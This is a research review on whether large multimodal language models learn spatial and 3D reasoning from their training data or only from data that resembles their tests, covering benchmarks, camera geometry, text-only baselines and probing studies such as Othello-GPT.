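# Evidence that large language models acquire spatial and 3D reasoning from multimodal training data, and what the evidence cannot show

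## Spatial reasoning, how models are trained, and the two explanations to be tested

Spatial reasoning means working out the position, orientation and size of things, and how these change when the things or the viewer move. People do it when they cross a crowded room or judge whether a box will fit on a shelf. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and the early ones were trained only on text, so all their information about space came from words. Developers now train them on images and video too. A language model that takes in images or video as well as text is called a multimodal model, or vision-language model (VLM).

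The strongest of these models score well on many spatial tests. On the *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions aimed at robotics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 82.1% of the questions about a single image and 74.4% of those about several images. The model may have scored this well because its training data included very similar questions, or because it learned something about space that carries over to questions unlike any in that data.

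### The parts of spatial reasoning

*Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) sorts spatial questions by what they ask for. Relational questions concern qualitative facts, such as whether the cup is left of the plate or which of two chairs is closer. Metric questions ask for a number, such as the distance in metres from a table to a wall. Others ask what a scene would look like from a different position, or which sequence of actions would reach a spatial goal, as when a robot must move one object to get to another.

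Spatial reasoning also includes mental rotation, which means imagining an object turning. The psychologists Shepard and Metzler showed that the time people need to match two objects increases linearly with the angle between them. Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, interprets this as a sign that people transform a representation of the object rather than simply looking up a stored view.

A wrong answer to any of these questions can have several causes. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates perception (taking in the scene), understanding (combining what is perceived into one coherent layout) and reasoning (mentally changing that layout to predict or plan). A model that cannot find the sofa in a photograph will give bad directions around it, even if its reasoning is good.

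Answers also vary in form. Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era*, count a sentence, a geometric quantity such as a 3D box, and an executable action as outputs of the same ability. Their definition also requires a specified reference frame, because many spatial questions have no single answer without one.

### Reference frames

Suppose a car faces north, an onlooker stands south of it, and a ball lies between them. In the onlooker's egocentric frame, the ball is in front of the car. In the object-centred frame, which uses the car's own front and back, the ball is behind the car. In the world-centred frame of a map, the ball is south of the car. If the onlooker walks round to the north side, the egocentric answer changes to "behind", while the other two stay the same.

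Languages differ even within the egocentric frame. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* that English speakers treat the car as if it faced them, so the nearer ball is "in front". Hausa speakers treat the car as if it faced the same way they do, so the farther ball is "in front". The nine models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to follow the English convention whatever the language of the question.

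*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that datasets rarely mark whose perspective a phrase takes. A caption that places a dog to the left of a man may mean left as seen in the picture or the man's own left, so a model trained on many such captions sees the same word used in contradictory ways. Mallahnezhad and colleagues found consistent reports that models have trouble switching between frames of reference or viewpoints on datasets that cover several.

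### Why one picture underdetermines a scene

The simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, treats all light as passing through a single point. An object that faces the camera then covers a predictable stretch of the picture:

width in pixels = f × width ÷ distance

Here f is the focal length, a number that grows as the lens zooms in. When f = 1000, a box 0.5 m wide at a distance of 2 m spans 1000 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 250 pixels. A box 1 m wide at 4 m also spans 1000 × 1 ÷ 4 = 250 pixels, so the two can't be told apart by the width of their outlines. Zoom adds a second ambiguity, since the small box at 4 m also spans 250 pixels when f = 2000.

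A second camera resolves the first ambiguity. If it is 0.1 m to the side and points the same way, each box shifts sideways in the new picture by f × 0.1 ÷ distance, which is 50 pixels for the small near box and 25 for the large far one. The ratio of the shifts shows that the large box is twice as far away as the small one, even if the focal length and the gap between the cameras are unknown. Calculating the distances in metres requires both numbers. Video from a moving camera provides the same kind of evidence, so it matters a great deal for inverse graphics, the recovery of a scene from pictures.

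With only one picture, people and models have to rely on what scenes are usually like. Chairs come in a narrow range of sizes, so a chair that looks small is probably far away. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, point out that this inference works only if the focal length is known or stays the same. To show this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, to draw 3D boxes around objects in photographs of indoor rooms. They scored it with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many of its boxes were right with how many of the real objects it found. The model scored 45.7 on ordinary test photographs, but only 24.3 when the same photographs were shrunk to 0.8 times their size and 31.6 when they were enlarged to 1.2 times.

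Resizing an image to 0.8 times its original size leaves the room unchanged but multiplies the focal length in pixels, f, by 0.8. A model that still assumes the training camera's focal length will divide every true distance by 0.8, and so place an object 2 m away at about 2.5 m. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of systematic drift in the predicted positions. The model had learned a rule for converting pixels to metres that worked only for images with the training camera's focal length.

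### How developers build and train a multimodal model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a widely used design with three parts. A vision encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the merger, compresses each block of two by two patches into one visual token, in the same format as the tokens, or word pieces, that a language model reads. The language model then takes in visual and text tokens together and produces text. Liu and colleagues identify the vision encoder as one source of weakness, because developers optimise it mainly to match pictures with words and only secondarily to represent 3D geometry faithfully.

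Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in two main phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict a huge mixed collection of data piece by piece. Qwen3-VL's pretraining began with about 67 billion tokens during which only the merger changed. Two stages of roughly a trillion tokens each then trained every part of the model, and a final stage of 100 billion tokens focused on very long inputs. In post-training, the model trains further on chosen examples or tasks. Qwen3-VL first learned to imitate about 1.2 million selected samples. The next step was text-only distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

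Models acquire most of their broad knowledge in pretraining, including what objects look like, how large they tend to be, how people describe rooms and how drawing code works. Post-training teaches a model to use this knowledge to follow instructions and reason at length, and it can add a specialised skill. Specialised training can also occur in pretraining. The Qwen team included purpose-built spatial questions there, whereas *GroundingPI* (2026), a model for locating things in images, was trained without specialised spatial data in its general visual stage. A skill acquired in pretraining may therefore still have come from practice on the task.

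### Which data carry spatial information

Captions are the most common source of spatial information, but they are imprecise. The Qwen team used a specialised model to rewrite web captions so that they describe spatial layouts as well as name objects. Even so, *SpatiaLab* (2026) faults existing pretraining for giving little explicit supervision on how objects block one another from view or how shapes change under geometric transformation.

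Code is far more exact. An SVG file is a drawing written as text, with coordinates for every shape, so pairing it with the picture it draws links the picture to a precise layout. Qwen3-VL's data include such pairs, along with screenshots matched to web-page code. *DM0* (2026), a robot model, was trained on images matched to code in the drawing languages TikZ and Graphviz. A script for a 3D model adds the third coordinate and the rotation of each part.

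Other data come with geometric labels. Each of the Qwen team's 3D training samples pairs a photograph and a phrase naming an object with a box that has nine degrees of freedom: three for position, three for size and three for orientation. Developers can also generate labelled questions in bulk. Mallahnezhad and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which software takes a 3D scan or estimates depth from an ordinary photograph, computes a fact from it, such as the distance between two objects, and inserts that fact into a sentence template. SpatialVLM, a 2024 project of this kind, defined 38 types of question and generated about two billion questions.

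Simulators can provide exact labels. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA computed answers from simulated cameras, object positions and depth. It also trained on questions about real images, posed in egocentric, world-centred and object-centred frames of reference. The fine-tuning data included 83,000 samples from a simulated household. In each sample, the model sees a scene and must choose the right action from a list.

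Robot demonstrations link images to movement. To train Cosmos 3, NVIDIA turned recorded demonstrations into target paths for the robot's gripper, marked as points on the camera image. A separate part of the model learned from the actions themselves, each of which links one video frame to the next.

All this affects how to interpret a test score. In 2022, people rarely asked a language model which of two mugs was closer to a robot's gripper, but developers now produce millions of questions like this.

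### Data coverage and spatial understanding as predictions

Data coverage is how far the training data already contain tasks and scenes like those in the test. Spatial understanding, as used here, is ability that carries over to layouts, viewpoints, objects and tasks unlike those in training. Both predict a good score on a test that resembles the training data, but they predict different results on an out-of-distribution test, whose items differ from the training data in a known way. If coverage explains the score, the score should fall as the items become less like the training data, and it may drop below the level of guessing where a habit from training points to the wrong answer. If understanding explains it, the score should hold up as long as the pictures still contain enough information to answer.

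In most photographs, the farther of two objects also appears higher up. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that this rule of thumb gives the right answer to 80.9% of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a test that uses real-world images, and the wrong answer to 10.7%. In the rest, the two objects sit at nearly the same height. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 73.3% where the rule works and 41.7% where it fails. An average over all the questions would have hidden most of that gap. On a second test, CV-Bench-3D, the same model scored 98.1% and 90.8%, so it depended on the rule much less there.

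A falling score does not prove thin coverage, because the altered test may be harder to see. Frey controlled for this with an adapted clinical test of memory for places. A model studies a computer-generated landscape and then picks the same place out of four candidates, with colours and textures changed every time. When the camera stayed put, GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in every trial. When the camera swung round by 45 degrees or more, accuracy fell to 31%, against 25% for guessing. A human observer scored 100% and 82% in the same two conditions. The model could evidently recognise the landscapes, and the change of viewpoint caused its errors.

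Frey then replaced the wrong candidates with landscapes whose layouts differed more from the correct one. On the rotated trials, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 31% to 55%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 39% to 85%. These gains imply that both models have some grasp of layout, but not a precise one. Both results date from September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was not among the sixteen models.

A score that holds up on a new test can still mislead, since that test may share source scenes or question templates with the training data. Mallahnezhad and colleagues reviewed 28 training datasets, and only 10 came with a main test that was independent of the pipeline behind the training data. Results on transfer between tests are mixed. A small model improved on five other spatial benchmarks after further training on only the *MultihopSpatial* (2026) training set. In *SpatiaLab*, fine-tuning helped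 with structured questions but did little for open-ended ones, and sometimes lowered performance on them.

The two explanations are ends of a scale, and both can be partly true of one model. A model may tell left from right in almost any picture but give reliable estimates in metres only for familiar cameras. Understanding may also come from wide coverage. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model the focal length of each camera, varied the cameras artificially during training and added depth knowledge from a specialised model, its F1 score on enlarged photographs rose from 39.1 to 52.1. Varying the cameras widened the coverage and helped produce a rule that depended less on any one camera.

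Researchers disagree about where current models fall on this scale. When a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot measure how much a test differs from that data, so they have to change the test in controlled ways and see how the score changes.

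## Models trained on text alone: written layouts, drawing by code, and probes

Models trained only on text and code, and tested without images, provide a baseline for judging the spatial reasoning of multimodal models. If a multimodal model answers a spatial question no better than a text-only model given the same facts in writing, its score is not evidence that images taught it anything about space.

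Models trained on text alone already have a fair amount of spatial ability, because text contains a lot of spatial information. It includes directions, descriptions of flats for rent, chess games recorded square by square, and code that places buttons by coordinates.

### Spatial questions in words

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SiT-Bench, 3,892 questions about scenes that the model is given only as text. Vision models wrote some of the questions, along with captions, for pictures of robots at work, floor plans, game scenes and simulated rooms. The team took the other questions from existing image tests and replaced the pictures with dense descriptions that include distances in metres and angles in degrees. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then removed questions whose answers were stated outright in the caption or could not be determined from it.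 Human experts reviewed the remaining questions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models trained only on text. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| | Chance | People | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 27.3 | 74.4 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 37.1 | 43.7 |
| Motion of the viewer or of objects | 50.0 | 83.0 | 56.4 | 78.2 | 60.6 | 85.8 |
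| Shift to another perspective | about 25 | 71.2 | 31.6 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 47.3 |
| Mental rotation | 25.0 | 68.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 37.0 |

Text-only models therefore beat chance, by about ten points when they answer at once and about seventeen when they reason first. Reasoning helps a lot with motion, probably because a description with distances and angles lets a model work out a movement by arithmetic, but it barely helps with mental rotation. Models did worst when they had to turn a written record of a walk into a map. People scored about 27 on that task, and no model reached 9. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall result, 59.5%, but Google also trains that model on images, so its score is little evidence of what text-only models can do.

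For *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), annotators described 100 photographs of rooms using a world-centred reference frame, an observer's or object's frame, or a mixture of the two. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with world-centred descriptions, 76.4% with mixed ones and 58.7% with those in an observer's or object's frame. Most of the other models were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and scored between 32% and 71% overall.

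One recurring error concerned a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The person's left side points east, but the models tended to answer west. That would be correct for someone standing and facing north, and west is also on the left of most maps. Jiang and colleagues take such errors as strong evidence that models rely on words that often occur together and do not build a coherent layout.

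The paper's own results are less clear-cut. Only 46 of the 485 questions used the observer's or object's frame, and none of those 46 asked for a change of perspective. On the 117 questions that did, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.3%, higher than its 74.6% on plain questions about position. The paper also argues that complete information makes models worse. In program-generated 2D scenes, four of seven models did score lower with a complete description than with a partial one. But the strongest of the seven, Qwen3-8B, scored 85.5% with the complete description and 80.0% with the partial one, and in 3D scenes five of the seven also scored higher with the complete description.

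DeepSeek-V3.2 thus gets 81% on one written test and 37% on another, although the chance level is nearly the same on both. The way a scene is written down accounts for some of this spread. *SpatialBench*, a set of maze tests from an ICLR 2026 workshop, includes the same kind of 5 × 5 maze in several notations. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the mazes written as a raw sequence of tokens and 34% of those written as a visual grid. A model that understood the maze should not depend so much on how it is written. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which tests models on synthetic household scenes, advises against relying on one average score for safety-critical uses because the average hides specific failures.

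Bai (2026), in *One Cognitive Loop Is Enough*, also raised the baseline scores of text-only models on several spatial tests with a training method that needs no images.

### Drawing by code

Multiple-choice questions let a model succeed by elimination. Drawing is a stricter test because the model must choose a position for every object. But a model may draw badly either because it has no good layout or because it has one and fails to express it in code.

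*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) introduces AM-Bench to separate the two. The team tested eight open models trained only on text and code, with 8 to 34 billion weights. Each model writes a short program that paints a 24 × 24 grid of cells using six commands, including one for rectangles and one for circles. The team invented the commands, so no model can have seen drawings made with them during training.

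In the translation task, the prompt gives the complete geometry, such as a red circle centred at row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 cells. It never calls the circle a sun, because the name might lead the model to reproduce a familiar drawing. Each shape's score is the area shared by the drawn and specified shapes, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, and random drawing would score 0.07. All eight models had a median score of 1, and 98.1% of 13,920 attempts cleared the pass mark of 0.6.

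In the layout task, the model is told what to draw and has to decide where the parts go. No single correct picture exists, so two vision models graded the results from 0 to 5. Scores varied widely. The first judge gave GLM-4 32B an average of 3.57 and CodeLlama 34B 1.75, although CodeLlama had translated specified shapes almost perfectly. CodeLlama often filled the canvas with one colour. Larger models did not always score higher, as Qwen2.5-Coder 14B beat Gemma 2 27B.

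The judges are the weak point of this experiment, and the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their grades. The second judge was more lenient by almost a point, so seven models reached the pass mark of 3.0 under it and only three under the first. Both judges ranked all eight models in the same order. Two people also compared pairs of drawings. Where they agreed with each other and the judge had a preference, the first judge matched their choice in 61 of 74 cases and the second in 46 of 60.

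Nedungadi and colleagues then asked for the same pictures as SVG files, which they reduced to the same 24 × 24 cells so that sharper rendering wouldn't help. Every model improved, by 0.37 points on average, and CodeLlama improved most. The researchers suspect the gain comes from training data rich in SVG files. But SVG also offers curves and other shapes that the six commands lack, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Familiarity with the format can't fully explain the models' drawing ability, because the better models composed reasonable pictures in commands they had never seen before.

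The evidence above concerns flat pictures. *VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) tests models on writing code that builds 3D scenes out of small cubes in the game engine Unreal. Rebuilding a given photograph in code is a different task, because the photograph supplies the layout.

### How a linear probe works

Scores and drawings show only a model's output. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier or formula that estimates a quantity, such as position, from these activations.

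The best-known spatial example is a study of Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave the model the names of 39,585 places around the world and saved the activations at the last token of each name. In the largest version, that is 8,192 numbers per place. Using some of the places, they fitted a weighted sum:

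predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the probe's weights. A second set of weights predicts longitude. The fitting method minimises the squared errors plus a penalty for large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The language model stays unchanged. The fitted formula then predicts the coordinates of places left out of the fitting.

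Gurnee and Tegmark scored these predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. Scores for the largest Llama-2 were 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored 0.93 for the world, so the simple sum predicts location there nearly as well.

However, the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country lies from the true coordinates used to fit it. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time when fitting the probe. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself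 holds something like a map, and acknowledge that it does not fully rule out a hierarchy of regional labels.

Unlike a test score, probing shows that a text-only model's activity contains enough information to place cities on a globe, even when nobody asks it about geography. But the model may never use that information, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They switched off single location-sensitive neurons, and for one of these, the predictions that got worse the most were in passages about climate. That hints that the model uses location information, but it doesn't test whether it uses the map as a whole.

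### Intervening on the activity

If a model uses a quantity, changing that quantity inside the network while keeping the input the same should change the output in a predictable way. Board games make this easy to check because the rules determine exactly which output is right.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves. Each square was an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. The model predicted an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time. When the team removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, the error rate was 0.02%,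 so the model had not simply memorised games.

A nonlinear probe could read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26% on an untrained network, so the lower rate depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

The researchers then adjusted the model's activations, from a middle layer upwards, without changing the list of moves. If square E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black. They then compared the model's proposed moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The proposals contained 2.68 errors on average without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, where the adjustment reduced the average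 from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have led to those boards, so the model must have computed its moves from its internal board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the Othello model's board with up to 99.6% accuracy if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the side of the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors. Late in the game, however, the model often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so it seems to use shortcuts as well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello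 World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them.

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict the next token can produce a spatial representation that the model uses. It is close to a best case, with one small board, fixed rules and millions of examples. In other models, a probe can find information that the model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models trained on nested brackets. To behave correctly, these models needed one attention link, to the most recent open bracket, but not the directions that a probe could read.

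Evidence from general language models is more mixed than the Othello results. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. But the sentence contains the word "above", so the probes may be detecting the word rather than a position. Stronger evidence is that the model's activation for "above and left" points in roughly the same direction as the sum of its activations for "above" and "left", although the match is close only after the activations are reduced to a few main dimensions. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on artificial sentences about layouts also worked on more natural ones in four languages. Shifting the activations along the probe's directions raised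 or lowered the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used harder tasks in which the prompt does not state the answer. A model reads, for example, that A is left of B and B is above C, and must relate A to C. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe could partly read relative positions (R² of 0.37), and the model answered 49% of these questions correctly in English. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe did just as well (0.38), but the model answered only 4% correctly. Such a low score suggests that it often failed to answer in the required single token. Either way, Llama's activations contained information about positions that its answers did not reflect. The probe could not read orientation after a turn in either model (R² of about zero), and Qwen's accuracy on those questions was close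 to chance. An and colleagues report that interventions could shift answers, but that the spatial information fades before the final layers, which determine the model's next word.

Nedungadi and colleagues also used a probe in the drawing experiment to test whether a model represents a layout before it writes any code. The probe read the activations after the prompt and predicted which parts of the canvas the model would fill. For GLM-4 32B, it could predict the layout that the other seven models tended to produce for the same prompt, with an R² of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for a formula given only the words of the prompt. It could not predict how GLM-4's own drawings differed from that shared layout (R² of 0.005), although the differences were consistent enough for a good probe to find. The model starts with a generic layout, such as where a house on a hill usually goes, and works out the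 rest as it draws.

An edit to the half-finished program supports this. The researchers stopped the model after its first shape and added the model's own second shape, either unchanged or moved to a part of the canvas that the model had originally left empty. GLM-4 went on drawing in 44% of cases when the shape was unchanged and in 85% when it was moved. Only a few digits in the code differed, so the model evidently keeps track of what those digits mean for the picture. But the team changed only the text, not the activations, so the result does not show that the layout read by the probe guides the drawing.

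### The same problem as text and as a picture

In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (NeurIPS 2024), Wang, Ming and colleagues posed each problem as text, as an image and as both. They compared multimodal models with their backbones, the language models they were built on. One task used a 5 × 5 grid of animals, given as a picture or as rows of words. Mistral-7B answered 62.1% of the grid questions correctly from text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which adds a vision encoder to that backbone, got 47.1% from the picture. Most multimodal models did worse than their backbones on this task and on a map task, and many scored close to chance.

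The comparison favours text, because a row of words already names each animal and its cell, while a model given a picture has to recognise them itself. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor perception rather than poor reasoning. The finding is also out of date as a description of what models can get from pictures, given GPT-6 Astra's high score on the BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark. Newer work has kept the paired design; for example, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) poses many of its tasks in both text and pictures.

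Another finding from Wang and colleagues has held up better. Given only the text, multimodal models often beat the language models they were built on, perhaps because training on images improved their handling of spatial descriptions. Guo and colleagues saw the same on SiT-Bench with newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and its text-only counterpart Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%, while the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 scored 45.5% and 42.6%. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on images builds a sense of space into the language model's weights.

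Images need not be the cause of this gap, because a vision version has also had a great deal of other further training, including on text. When both 8B models reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to 45.7% against 45.0%, so the text-only model could nearly make up for Qwen3-VL's extra training by reasoning longer, at least on questions whose descriptions already contain distances and angles.

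Specialised spatial training helped even less on SiT-Bench. Space-Qwen-3B, a model trained for spatial questions about images, scored 27.3%, the same as guessing, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 35.5%. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B, built for reasoning about the physical world, matched Qwen3-VL-8B's score without thinking. If spatial training on images had taught these models something general about space, it should have improved their scores on text questions at least a little. Guo and colleagues suggest that such training sets are too narrow and rely too much on templates.

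Some researchers now use models' strength with text to make up for their weakness with pictures. In *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hua, Yin and colleagues prompt a multimodal model, given a video, to write a description of the 3D scene that is independent of the camera's viewpoint before it answers. They attribute the weakness to models' failure to form a structured layout from visual input, a step between perception and reasoning.

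## Scores on questions about images and video

Most of the evidence on how well multimodal models reason about space comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Scores on spatial benchmarks have risen quickly since 2024. How to interpret the scores depends on how the benchmark makers obtained the true answers and how they scored the models' replies.

### How researchers build a spatial benchmark

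Many benchmarks take their answers from 3D scans, as training questions often do. Someone films a room with a camera that also records depth, software reconstructs the surfaces, and people label the objects. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated the answers in *SpaceCast-Bench* from scans of 182 indoor scenes. To find the direction of one object from another, their program compares the objects' centres on the floor plan and picks one of eight directions. To decide whether an object is visible, it traces straight lines from the camera and checks whether anything blocks them. The team discarded cases close to the boundary between two answers, and at least two people reviewed each question.

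In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used exact positions from a simulator for questions about simulated homes. A second set of questions was about real videos of robots at tables. Exact positions weren't available for these videos, so they estimated them with AI models that outline objects and predict depth, and kept only questions that left a margin for error.

For ordinary photographs, people usually write the questions and answers. The 1,400 questions in *SpatiaLab* went through three rounds of checks. However, *SpatialScore* (Wu, 2026) found wrong or ambiguous answers in six existing benchmarks, including CV-Bench and SITE-Bench. Even a perfect model would score below 100% on such a test.

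A multiple-choice score is the percentage of correct answers, and the chance level is the score expected from guessing. Chance is 25% with four options, and between 5% and 7% when a model has to name the three closest objects, as in some FlowBench questions.

Questions that ask for a number need partial credit, because nobody can read a distance off a video to the centimetre. VSI-Bench, a widely used test from late 2024, applies ten tolerances to each answer, from 50% of the true value down to 5% in steps of five points:

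score = number of tolerances larger than the relative error ÷ 10

If the true distance is 3 m and the model answers 2.5 m, the relative error is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 16.7%. That is within the seven tolerances from 50% to 20%, so the answer scores 0.7. An answer off by at least half the true value scores zero.

The human baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions, and its reliability varies. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 students and collected 20 answers to each problem, while Liu and colleagues collected 120 answers in total for their simulated homes. The baseline also depends on the answer format. People scored 87.6% on SpatiaLab when they chose from four options and 64.9% when they wrote their own answers.

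### From "Not yet" to 72 on VSI-Bench

Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked whether spatial cognition emerges in frontier models and answered "Not yet". Their benchmark, SPACE, presented at ICLR 2025, adapts tests from cognitive science. Some test whether a model can build a map of a large environment, and others test its attention, its memory, or its reasoning about small shapes and layouts. The models scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition.

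VSI-Bench, from the same period, has 5,130 questions about 288 videos, which Hua and colleagues describe as first-person views of indoor scenes. The eight question types include counting objects, estimating the size of a room, judging directions and planning a route. Guessing gives a score of about 34, and people score about 79. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.4. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.0 in August 2025.

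Since then, smaller models with extra training on spatial questions have scored highest. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, reported 68.8 for SenseNova-SI. In November, *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3 for a model with 10 billion weights, within seven points of the human score. Progress without extra training has been slower. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reported 61.4 for a method that changes only how a model works through the question.

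The specially trained models have a narrow skill that did not carry over to a benchmark with different questions. One of them, Cambrian-S-7B, scores 67.5 on VSI-Bench, according to *SpatialDuet* (2026). Li and colleagues tested it and five other specialised models, including a version of SenseNova-SI, on SpaceCast-Bench. All six scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, and guessing scores 25.9%. Unfamiliar rooms probably don't explain the low scores, because SpaceCast-Bench uses two of the three scan collections behind VSI-Bench.

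### Three tests on which people led the models of 2025

Research teams answered the early gains with harder tests. The results below all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

SpatiaLab uses cluttered photographs from the web and the team's own cameras. The average picture contains 21 objects, about 12 of them partly hidden. The best model on the multiple-choice version, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, against 87.6% for people. The best model on the written version, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, against 64.9% for people. GPT-5-mini did better on relative position (62.7%) than on size and scale (44.8%).

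Visual clutter might explain such failures. To avoid it, Lu and colleagues collected 2,000 school problems with plain line diagrams, from primary to high school level, from textbooks and exam websites. In one type, the diagram shows a solid from some sides and the model must work out a missing view. People solved 96.3% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 58.5%. No model from outside OpenAI and Google solved more than 27%. The gap was therefore wide even without clutter, though models could still fail by misreading the diagrams, including the dashed lines that mark hidden edges.

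These results are already dated. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 0% on the problems that require calculating a geometric property, while GPT-5, released four months later, scored 52.3%.

A third test does not require the model to name directions or give measurements. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, used three realistic computer-generated views of the same room. They erased an object from the second view, filled in the background, and pasted in the same object as it appears in the third view. A chair might then face a direction that is impossible given the first view, while everything else still matches. The model sees the first view and the altered one, with the objects labeled by letter, and must identify the impossible object.

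People found it in 84.8% of 615 pairs. GPT-5 scored highest among the models at 34.2%, compared with 7.9% for guessing. More reasoning did not help; GPT-5 scored 30.2% at its highest effort setting. Most models did substantially better on distant objects than on close ones, whereas people did about equally well on both. Traces of the pasting may have helped people, so their score may overstate their sense of geometry. Even so, a model that combined the two views into one layout should have done much better than 34%.

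### Predicting a change that no picture shows

All these tests concern scenes as they are, but a robot also needs to know what its actions will do to a scene. SpaceCast-Bench, from a team at Zhejiang University, tests this with 3,862 questions. Some are about the room in the photographs. Others describe a change that the model never sees, such as moving a bed 1.5 m north, and ask about the result. In a third group, the whole layout rotates by some angle.

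The best of 21 models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, and people scored 87.2%. The 21 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable or Google's Gemini 4. An earlier test of the same ability, *CausalSpatial*, found a similar gap, where people scored 84% and GPT-5 scored 54%.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.1% on the unchanged rooms, 45.3% after a change to one object and 69.4% after a rotation of the whole layout. The rotation probably didn't lower the score because it shifts every direction by the same angle, so a model that knows the original direction only has to add that angle. Moving one object by 1.5 m changes its direction from other objects by an amount that depends on the distances between them, which the model has to estimate from the photographs.

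Some models did worse than guessing after a rotation. SenseNova-SI scored 16.1%, against 27.4% for guessing. That could happen if a model ignored the change and answered for the room in the photographs, because the change alters the answer in 2,217 of the 2,494 questions that include one.

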